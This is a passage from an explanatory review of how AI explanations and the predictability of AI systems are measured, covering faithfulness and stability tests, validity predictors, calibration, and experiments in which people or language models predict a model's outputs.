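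Attention scored as high on stability as the others, although it was the least faithful of the three. This is not very surprising, because a chart that showed the same three bars every day would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Instability isn't always a fault, either. When the temperature is at the one-rule adviser's 110 °C threshold, a tiny change in it changes the recommendation, so a faithful explanation should change too.

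Retraining produced much bigger differences than noise did. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data with different random starting points, and the two sets of explanations agreed only moderately (0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion). If a vendor retrains the adviser, a plant could therefore see the sensors ranked differently for an identical machine. These scores can't be used to tell whether the explanation method is unstable or the two networks rely on different sensors. If the networks do rely on different sensors, the explanations should differ, but that is still a problem for a maintenance engineer who has learned to look at one particular sensor.

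A more basic check, randomisation, tests whether an explanation depends on what the network learned. The engineer replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which erases that learning, and recomputes the explanation. If the heatmap looks much the same as before, it can't have depended on what the network learned. It may only be highlighting edges in a photograph, or spikes in a sensor signal, that would stand out whatever the model did. *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) made this problem well known. Nguyen and colleagues cite it but did not run the check on their engines. The check is most useful for ruling methods out, because an explanation that changes with the weights depends on the model somehow but may still describe it incorrectly.

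### Forecasting success and failure

Even a faithful and stable explanation does not give the operator a forecast of whether the next recommendation will be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets out a research programme on such forecasts and defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators" of present and future AI ecosystems. A validity indicator is any measurable outcome that someone cares about, such as correctness, safety or energy use. An ecosystem can range from one person using one system to the whole field.

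The programme's example of the failed parcel delivery contrasts explaining a failure with anticipating it. The paper adds that anticipation has a practical advantage because people can check a prediction against what happens. If someone predicts that the robot will fail on Tuesday, they can see on Tuesday whether it does. Explanations are harder to check because the true cause of an output inside a large network is rarely observable, and a language model can produce a human-sounding explanation that does not describe the actual cause.

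Predicting whether a system will be right is a different task from predicting its output. The paper describes a classifier that gives every case the same label. It is about as simple and explainable as a system can be, and anyone can predict its output, but predicting its errors would require solving the original classification problem. Similarly, if a compressor adviser always recommended "no change", the operator would know what it was going to recommend but would not know when to ignore it.

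People can make these forecasts, and so can the system itself, by reporting its own confidence. The programme's main interest is in a separate model, a validity predictor, which learns from past successes and failures. It can work before the system runs, and it can use information that the system never receives, such as how other systems did on the same task. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor in some permitted family can achieve:

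$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}, v)\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the forecast, $v$ is what happened, $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts and $\mathcal{F}$ is the family, for instance all simple curves on one variable. Predictability in this sense depends on the forecaster and its resources. The paper's six self-driving cars all average 62.5 per cent. Two of them fail in no simple pattern, but a more powerful predictor might be able to predict even those failures.

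A simplified version, in which each journey either succeeds or fails, shows how the arithmetic works. (The paper also allows partial success.) The car completes five journeys in every eight, and before each one a forecaster states the probability $p$ that it will succeed. The Brier score is the mean squared error of her forecasts, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better:

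$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - v_i)^2$$

A forecaster who knows only the average gives 0.625 every time. She is off by 0.375 on each of the five successes and by 0.625 on each of the three failures:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.375^2 + 3 \times 0.625^2}{8} \approx 0.234$$

Suppose that three journeys in eight are foggy, and that the car completes every clear journey and no foggy ones. A forecaster who can see the weather gives a probability of 1 on clear days and 0 on foggy ones, and she scores 0. If fog makes no difference to the car, seeing the weather doesn't help her, and she still scores 0.234. If the car completes 90 per cent of clear journeys and one in six foggy ones, it still completes 62.5 per cent overall. Her best forecasts are then 0.9 and 0.167, and she scores 0.108.

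A good Brier score does not make a car worth using, since a car that never arrives is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, therefore score each system together with its predictor. They measure what share of cases the predictor can accept while keeping the system's failures below a chosen limit. With a limit of one failure in ten, the three cars compare as follows:

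| Effect of fog | Brier score, knowing the average | Brier score, knowing the fog | Journeys she can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the outcome | 0.234 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Matters a lot | 0.234 | 0.108 | 62.5% |
| None | 0.234 | 0.234 | none |

Passengers can't use the car in the last row at all under this rule, although it arrives as often as the others.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn against comparing Brier scores between systems with different success rates. If an adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, always forecasting a 0.99 chance of success gives a Brier score of 0.0099. A vendor who advertises a score of 0.01 for such an adviser may therefore have a predictor that cannot tell when the adviser is more likely to be wrong.

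Even a modest predictor can be useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which GPT-3 models did routine data-formatting tasks. A small predictor rejected the tasks it gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

### How well validity predictors work on unseen cases

The simplest forecast is that a system will succeed at what people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this forecast in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 language models and five kinds of task, including addition and anagrams. They scored each question's difficulty by how likely people thought the average person would be to fail it. The models made more errors on harder questions, so human difficulty has some predictive value, but almost no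 level of difficulty was low enough to eliminate errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions and still failed some very easy ones. The exception was science questions, on which GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

Those models date from 2020 to 2023, so their error rates are out of date. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, replaces the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o scored 16,108 questions on these scales. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a predictor to forecast success from the demand scores and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. Training each predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop.

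They judged the predictors by a measure called AUROC. Take one question that the language model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the higher chance of success to the one it got right, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For comparison they trained two predictors on the wording of the questions instead. One used a numerical summary of the words, and the other was itself a language model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the preprint of the same work, give these averages, weighted towards the more accurate models:

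| Questions in the test | Demand scores | Summary of the words | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the language model did as well as the demand scores, though it took 300 hours to train on a single graphics processor. On questions from new sources, the demand scores predicted best, but less accurately than before. Their AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The predictor based on a summary of the words did slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned which words went with which benchmark. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline in the demand scores' accuracy mainly to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations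 of demands, and few of the questions were hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong. If they are right, forecasts for a more capable system will need harder test cases, which take more effort to write.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that these forecasts were about 88 per cent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is close to the AUROC values for those models on familiar tasks (0.882 and 0.870). If it was taken from those values, it is not the share of forecasts that were correct, and it does not apply to new benchmarks.

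These results concern language models that answer written questions, and the scales don't yet cover robotics. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adds that such profiles describe a model in isolation, whereas companies increasingly deploy models with memory, planning modules and tools that make up for some of their weaknesses. A forecast for the model alone may therefore not hold for the deployed system.

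*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studied robot-control models, which are closer to industrial machinery. It trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to forecast whether an attempt in progress would fail. A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover, so the researchers restored saved simulator states and let the robot continue from each one to estimate when recovery stopped being likely. Before that point, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). This is clearly better than chance, but an operator relying on the classifier would have to accept many false alarms or miss many failures.

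A high AUROC can also make a predictor seem more useful than it is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write software, points out that task difficulty, model ability or chance can each produce a high AUROC. For example, a predictor for the compressor adviser might learn only that wet gas causes errors. Its overall AUROC would look good, but it could not distinguish a sound wet-gas recommendation from a bad one. The paper therefore proposes comparing successes and failures on the same task, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

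### Calibration, repeatability and unfamiliar inputs

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. The forecaster who gave every journey 0.625 was perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts were no help in choosing a day to travel because they lacked discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, which AUROC measures. The operator needs discrimination to know which recommendations to doubt, and calibration to set a threshold for refusing them. A rule such as "refuse anything below 95 per cent" makes sense only if recommendations given a 95 per cent chance of success succeed about 95 per cent of the time. In the 2026 results, calibration worsened much less than discrimination on new material. The average gap between forecast and outcome grew from about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to about 4 on new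 benchmarks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, running them as agents on research tasks and simulated customer service. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration, meaning how closely the agents' confidence matched how often they succeeded, had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separated the tasks they had completed correctly from those they had failed, had improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Because the agents gave these ratings after finishing, the ratings come too late to prevent actions already taken during the task, such as issuing a refund.

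Repeatability means getting the same result when the same system runs on the same input again. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored it by

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low in all 15 models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

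*Beyond accuracy* evaluated 12 language models as tools for automating medical assessment and found that several were flawless on every run they completed but failed outright on another. Anyone who had tested these models only once, on a good run, would have ranked them among the best.

Repeated runs also show how much of the unpredictability a better forecaster could remove. If an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of identical attempts, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. No validity predictor can do better on that task unless it has information about what differs between the runs. An adviser that always gives the same answer to the same readings may be wrong every time, but the lowest possible score for forecasting its validity is zero, so any forecasting error is in principle avoidable.

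All these figures come from test cases, so they hold only while the machine's conditions resemble the tests. Engineers therefore also want to detect inputs outside the operational design domain. A typical detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when that distance passes a threshold. It could catch the broken sensor that read 140 °C on a cool machine, because that temperature would not fit the pressure and load. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) notes that such a detector can establish that an input is unusual but not how reliable the prediction is. The adviser may handle an unusual input correctly, and it may also fail on an ordinary one without triggering an alarm.

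### Where the measurements fall short

Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that test results cannot always distinguish between models that will behave differently in use. For example, two compressor advisers might be identical except that one ignores a sensor for liquid in the gas and the other reacts to it strongly. If the gas is always dry during testing, the sensor always reads zero and the two advisers make the same recommendations in every case. Their accuracy, calibration and Brier scores are therefore identical, as is any other figure calculated from the inputs, outputs and correct answers. When wet gas arrives, one of them goes badly wrong, and the buyer could not have worked out which from the test results.

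An engineer with access to the models' internals could have told them apart by measuring how sensitive each one was to the liquid sensor. Tests of explanations can therefore reveal a danger that tests of predictability miss, which is a good reason to run both. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would also give a warning, but only once the wet gas had arrived. The theorem shows that such pairs of models can exist but, as Shakhovska and colleagues say, it does not show how common they are. The engineer's inspection is not always possible, because many vendors sell access to a model without revealing its weights.

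A validity predictor can be as opaque as the system it monitors. In the 2025 comparison, one predictor was itself a language model, and no other method was better at predicting the success of other language models on familiar tasks. An operator who gets a warning from such a predictor doesn't know what to be careful about. The demand scores are more informative because they can show that a question needs more logical reasoning than the model has managed before. They also predicted success better than the language model did on new benchmarks. This suggests that human-readable features may sometimes help prediction, though one comparison is weak evidence.

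*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of test. It argues that an account of a model's inner workings should predict what the model will do in untested conditions, so that people can anticipate failures. By that standard, passing a deletion test is not enough for a heatmap, because the test shows the effect of removing the inputs that mattered in a past case, while the operator needs to know what the model will do in the next one.

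A faithful explanation can also be as useless to its reader as the vendor's bar chart was to the operator. For each engine, Integrated Gradients produces hundreds of numbers, one for every sensor at each of 30 time steps. The deletion test does not measure whether a technician can understand them.

For the same reason, none of these measurements tests understandability, which depends on an audience. A week's training might help the night shift understand the adviser, but it would not change the adviser's faithfulness, stability, calibration or Brier score. The closest any of this work comes to testing understandability is a check in the 2026 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, in which five people scored a sample of questions on the 18 scales and agreed well with one another and with GPT-4o. The check shows that people can apply the scales to a question, but not that someone who reads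 a model's profile on those scales can tell where the model will fail.

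## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

Researchers test whether explanations help people anticipate a model by asking them to predict its outputs. They call a model simulatable to the extent that people can do this, and they test simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

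A forward question about the compressor adviser might be: "Discharge temperature is 113 °C, demand is high and vibration is 5 mm/s. What will the adviser recommend?" A counterfactual question might be: "At 112 °C the adviser recommended a 10 per cent cut. What would it have recommended at 109 °C?" *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which participants alter the input themselves to try to change the output.

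### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a procedure that later studies have adapted. Their forward test has four stages:

1. **Training.** The participant studies 16 examples, each with the model's output and the correct answer, but no explanations.
2. **Baseline predictions.** She predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. **Explanations.** She goes back to the 16 training examples, which now come with explanations.
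4. **Second round.** She predicts the model's output again on the inputs from stage 2, still without seeing explanations of them.

In the counterfactual test, both rounds show an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. The second round adds an explanation of the original output. In both tests the measure is the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

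If the compressor operator predicts 12 of 20 recommendations correctly before seeing explanations and 15 of 20 afterwards, $\Delta$ is 15 percentage points. One person answering 20 questions could easily gain that much by luck, so researchers need many answers. They also need the baseline, because she might have reached 75 per cent without explanations, just by watching the adviser.

Several controls stop participants from scoring well without learning anything about the model. The most important is to withhold explanations of the inputs they are tested on, because an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a common method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays the model's predicted probability, which participants could copy. Hase and Bansal therefore explained the training examples but not the test inputs. In their counterfactual test,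 they explained the original input but not the altered one.

Participants can also predict a model's output by answering the underlying question themselves. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who knows the subject and ignores the model will predict its output correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, which makes this strategy no better than guessing. In their counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the output. Hase and Bansal also required participants to answer every question, because otherwise a method that produced narrow rules would score well on the few cases its rules covered.

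### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the most influential words or details with their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would change the output, Prototype showed a similar known case, and Composite combined all four. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by type of data and then by type of test:

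| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on tables and Prototype in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Among twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no method worked, so these two results are not strong evidence that either method helps. The margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points either way, so the other results are not strong evidence that the remaining methods fail. Composite's poor result is a little surprising, because it contained everything the other methods offered.

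One of the failures shows that a predictive explanation needs to cover cases where its condition doesn't hold. The network had rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of that word as the condition for the rating. The altered review said "teary" instead and had two other changes, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and gave no information about what the network would do. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct. Similarly, if an explanation of the adviser's cut covers only temperatures above 110 °C, the compressor operator can't use it to predict what the adviser will do at 109 °C.

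Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so any improvement might come from practice. (If so, the true gains were smaller still, unless tiredness in the second round hid some of them.) Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each person to only one condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's output and usually a heatmap of the areas that influenced it, then predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps.

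One group received a decoy, a heatmap of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. This controlled for the possibility that any picture would make people pay more attention. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, with the best of six heatmap methods for each task:

| Task | No heatmap | Decoy | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
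| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Colin and colleagues report these results as a ratio instead of a difference, so the best husky score is 1.34 times the baseline. Three of the six methods beat the baseline significantly on each of the first two tasks. None did on the fox task, which the researchers had chosen because the model often confused the foxes.

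The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so a heatmap that highlighted the background gave people a rule they could apply to the next photograph. On the foxes, a heatmap could show which regions the model used but not which features of those regions affected its output. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the model associates a given class with pointed ears or round ones, and the compressor operator had the same difficulty on Thursday. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. They think this explains the failure better than low faithfulness, which did not track usefulness.

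### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A person may predict a model's outputs well and still fail to notice when those outputs are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. The model was a formula for the price of New York apartments. Each participant had a version with either two or eight features, and the formula was either shown or hidden. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for every test case but one.

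In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each new apartment, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that people who could see the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw no formula.

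The researchers found no significant difference in how closely people followed the simple, visible model and the hidden eight-feature one on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have improved their estimates. They had also expected people to follow the simple model more closely.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, where participants had estimated every price before they saw the model.

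Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The displayed numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction may also have kept their own estimates close to it, whereas those who could not see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the layout and so started from a lower figure. In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and those who saw the formula still did worse, so the second cause cannot fully explain the result. When a message warned participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the researchers no longer found a significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not.

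These results matter for safety because a simulation test gives people credit for correctly predicting an output even when the output is wrong. If the compressor's temperature sensor fails and reads 140 °C, an operator who knows that the adviser recommends a cut above 110 °C will predict the recommendation correctly, but the test won't show whether she would have refused it. The apartment experiments suggest that knowing the rule may make her a little less likely to look for the fault, at least if nothing draws her attention to it.

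### Language models' explanations of themselves

Language models can explain their answers in fluent sentences, which seem more useful than heatmaps or weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's next answer. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question that required some reasoning, such as whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. They then predicted its answer to a related question, such as whether the mountain would still stick out if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

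The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. The researchers told them to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong, to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and to guess if they had no idea. These were the results for the people:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

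Confidence rose sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. Hong and Roth fairly describe the human gain as modest and uneven. However, their broader conclusion that explanations improve prediction for people as well as machines rests on about two extra correct answers per hundred. With 700 questions, that difference may well be due to chance.

The results also depended on how the follow-up question differed from the first. When it added background facts, accuracy was 76 per cent without explanations and 82 per cent with them. When it reversed an assumption, as in the rising sea example, the figures were only 36 and 40 per cent, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Questions that reverse an assumption are the closest to what an operator needs to know, which is how the output will change when conditions change.

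Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also applied to the new question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme of free and reduced-price school lunches, and a participant used this to work out its answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from this how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

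Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models. Explanations raised the models' scores much more than people's, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the people always had to choose. In one condition, the weaker model attempted 44 per cent of the questions without explanations and 77 per cent with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 36 to 66 per cent, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81 to 85 per cent.

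If we roughly correct for the declined questions by assuming that the model would have guessed half of them right, its accuracy rises from about 64 to 77 per cent, a gain of 14 points instead of 30. That is still much more than people gained. The model's predictions also matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanation.

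### Quizzes, self-ratings and prediction scores

Most studies of explanations do not ask people to predict the model's output. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people perform a task with explanations, whether they trust the model when they should, or how much they say they understand and trust it. Researchers usually test understandability with such self-ratings or with a comprehension quiz.

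A quiz checks what someone has taken in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, asked participants how many features the model used before letting them continue. This is a sensible way to check that people have read the instructions, but they can pass without being able to predict any of the model's prices. A harder quiz, in which people state the model's rule in their own words, comes closer to testing what they know about future cases.

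Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a question of this harder kind alongside a forward simulation test. They showed 200 people curves that resembled sensor readings. A simulated AI put each curve in Class A if it contained an added peak and in Class B if it contained an added valley. Random bumps of similar size hid the added feature, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. Participants still had to see whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley, and work out that this determined the class. They had 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it.

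The researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it overlapped the real one fully or only partly, with a different group of people for each level:

| Overlap with the real region | Correct predictions | People who stated the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants would score 50 per cent by guessing. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have done without one. Heatmaps with 70 per cent overlap were of almost no use, even though they were still mostly in the right place. The average of 69 per cent with perfect heatmaps is misleading, because many participants scored very well while others stayed near chance.

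The group with perfect heatmaps also gives some idea of how often the ability to explain a system and the ability to predict it come apart:

| | Predicted at least 16 of 20 | Predicted fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the rule correctly | 12 | 2 |
| Did not | 11 | 26 |

Thirteen of the 51 people could either state the rule or predict the outputs well, but not both. Nearly all of those who could state the rule also predicted well, but about half of the good predictors could not state it. Among these people, an employer who tested only whether they could state the rule would pass few poor predictors but fail many good ones. This test would have worked much worse with the slightly displaced heatmaps, where 9 of the 17 people who stated the rule predicted fewer than 16 outputs correctly. These numbers are small, and the brief written answers are an imperfect measure because some people may have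 known the rule but been unable to put it into words, and Baer and colleagues may have counted a passing mention of "peaks" as correct.

Self-ratings were a worse guide to prediction accuracy than the written answers. With perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, where predictions were close to guesswork, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, but in most other cases almost none. Ratings would therefore be least useful for checking a plant's explanations when those explanations were bad.

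Hase and Bansal had found something similar in 2020, when they asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but had no clear effect on how well the students predicted the model's output, and higher ratings did not reliably accompany correct predictions.

These questions are about understanding or quality, and people might more accurately judge their ability to predict if asked about it directly. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to do this in *Perceived System Predictability*. Its six statements include "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They gave it to 200 people who had studied 20 outputs of a simple program for judging the mood of restaurant reviews and then predicted its outputs on new reviews.

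The program added up a score for each word and often got reviews wrong, for instance because it mishandled "not". Some participants saw which words had mattered, as a heatmap or a bar chart, and some saw only the outputs. For others, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, which made the program harder to predict. The questionnaire and the prediction scores responded to different things:

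| Change | Effect on felt predictability | Effect on correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | higher | none found |
| Random noise in the program | none found | lower |

The overall correlation between how predictable people found the program and how often they predicted it correctly was 0.05, close to zero. A more complex analysis that also accounted for trust and other factors found a moderate link, so the questionnaire does provide some information. In the same analysis, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

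The lack of an effect from explanations is weak evidence that they don't help, because each version of the display had only 25 participants and neither the heatmap nor the bar chart showed whether a word had counted for or against a good review. These limitations explain less well why participants failed to notice the noise. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. In an earlier experiment with coloured shapes, where nobody could have had an opinion about the right answer, ratings did vary with how predictable the system was.

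If that is correct, experienced operators might be especially prone to the mistake, because they have strong opinions about what a compressor needs. The operator may feel sure that the adviser will recommend a cut when she is only sure that a cut is needed.

Participants' scores on this questionnaire also correlated strongly (0.86) with their scores on an older one that covers transparency, understandability and predictability together. The two overlap in content, but the result suggests that feeling able to understand a system is hard to distinguish from feeling able to predict it, even though a person can have one ability without the other. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of both their understanding and their trust, so it remains unclear whether those people could predict the AI any better.

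### From online tests to the control room

The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers and students. Colin and colleagues' sessions lasted about 5 to 8 minutes, and half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished within about 12 minutes. The operator at the other station took two winters to learn when his adviser would recommend a cut. A wrong prediction about a fox or an apartment also has no consequences. Trained operators with real equipment might get more out of the same explanations, or they might have less time to read them. Studies in simulators could test this.

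The choice of test cases is a bigger problem. If the compressor adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, a test of 20 randomly chosen readings has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no wrong recommendations ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). Researchers therefore have to add failures on purpose, as Hase and Bansal did by making the model wrong on half the inputs. But someone who has just seen a system fail on half the examples is probably more alert than an operator who has watched it succeed for months. Of these experiments, only the apartment study looked specifically at how people handle rare inputs that produce large errors.

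An average score also gives every missed prediction equal weight. An operator who correctly predicts 19 ordinary recommendations but misses the one dangerous cut in wet gas scores 95 per cent. A plant would need to score the dangerous cases separately and include enough of them for the result to be reliable.

Simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is the most direct behavioural test of a predictive explanation because people must do what the explanation is meant to help them do. Quizzes test what people remember instead, while ratings record how they feel. Baer and colleagues call prediction a minimal requirement because explanations that cannot support it in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is reasonable for explanations meant for the public, but less convincing for those meant for specialists, because Baer and colleagues deliberately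 chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless. An operator might be able to use an explanation that means nothing to someone without the operator's knowledge.

Forward questions can also be too demanding. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal argue that a better criterion is whether people can predict how a change in the input will change the output. If a model adds up the weights of a thousand words, people can't work out the total in their heads, but they can look up one word's weight and see which way removing it would push the result. Similarly, an operator might not be able to calculate what an advisory system with forty inputs will recommend, but might know that another two degrees would make it recommend a cut.

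In a test of a safety-critical system, operators should first predict what the system will recommend, then see the actual recommendation and say whether they would accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly asked people to guess what price a model would predict and then to give their own estimate. If they had asked only for the first guess, showing people the two-feature formula would have looked like a clear success.

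## Experiments in which language models stand in for people

Hase and Bansal's students made too few predictions to show which kinds of explanation worked. Researchers have since begun to use language models as participants. This simulator reads an explanation of another model, the target, and predicts how the target will answer a new question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, collected more than 21,000 such predictions, covering six kinds of explanation and three targets. A simulator can also predict the target's answer to the same question with and without an explanation, in separate prompts. Because no memory carries over between prompts, practice can't explain any improvement, although it could have explained the students' improvement.

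### One trial, from prompt to score

Hong and Roth's targets were three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulator was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. One trial went like this:

1. The target answered a starter question about a passage and explained its answer.
2. The researchers asked the target a follow-up question about the same passage and stored its answer. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the target replied "NA", meaning that the passage did not say.
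3. The simulator received the starter question, the target's answer to it and the follow-up question. Its instructions were to predict what the same model would answer, even if the first answer was wrong. It predicted that the office was founded in 1890.
4. In a new prompt, the simulator received the same material plus the explanation, which pointed out that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. This time it predicted "NA".
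5. A program compared both predictions with the stored answer and counted the trial as an improvement.

With Llama as the target and its step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, 332 of 1,204 trials improved, 43 got worse and 829 stayed the same. The gain in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{332 - 43}{1204} \approx 24.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is far more than people have gained from explanations in most experiments. But in the trial above, the explanation practically contained the answer to the follow-up question, so the simulator learned something about the passage, perhaps without learning anything about how the target behaves.

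### Which explanations helped the simulators

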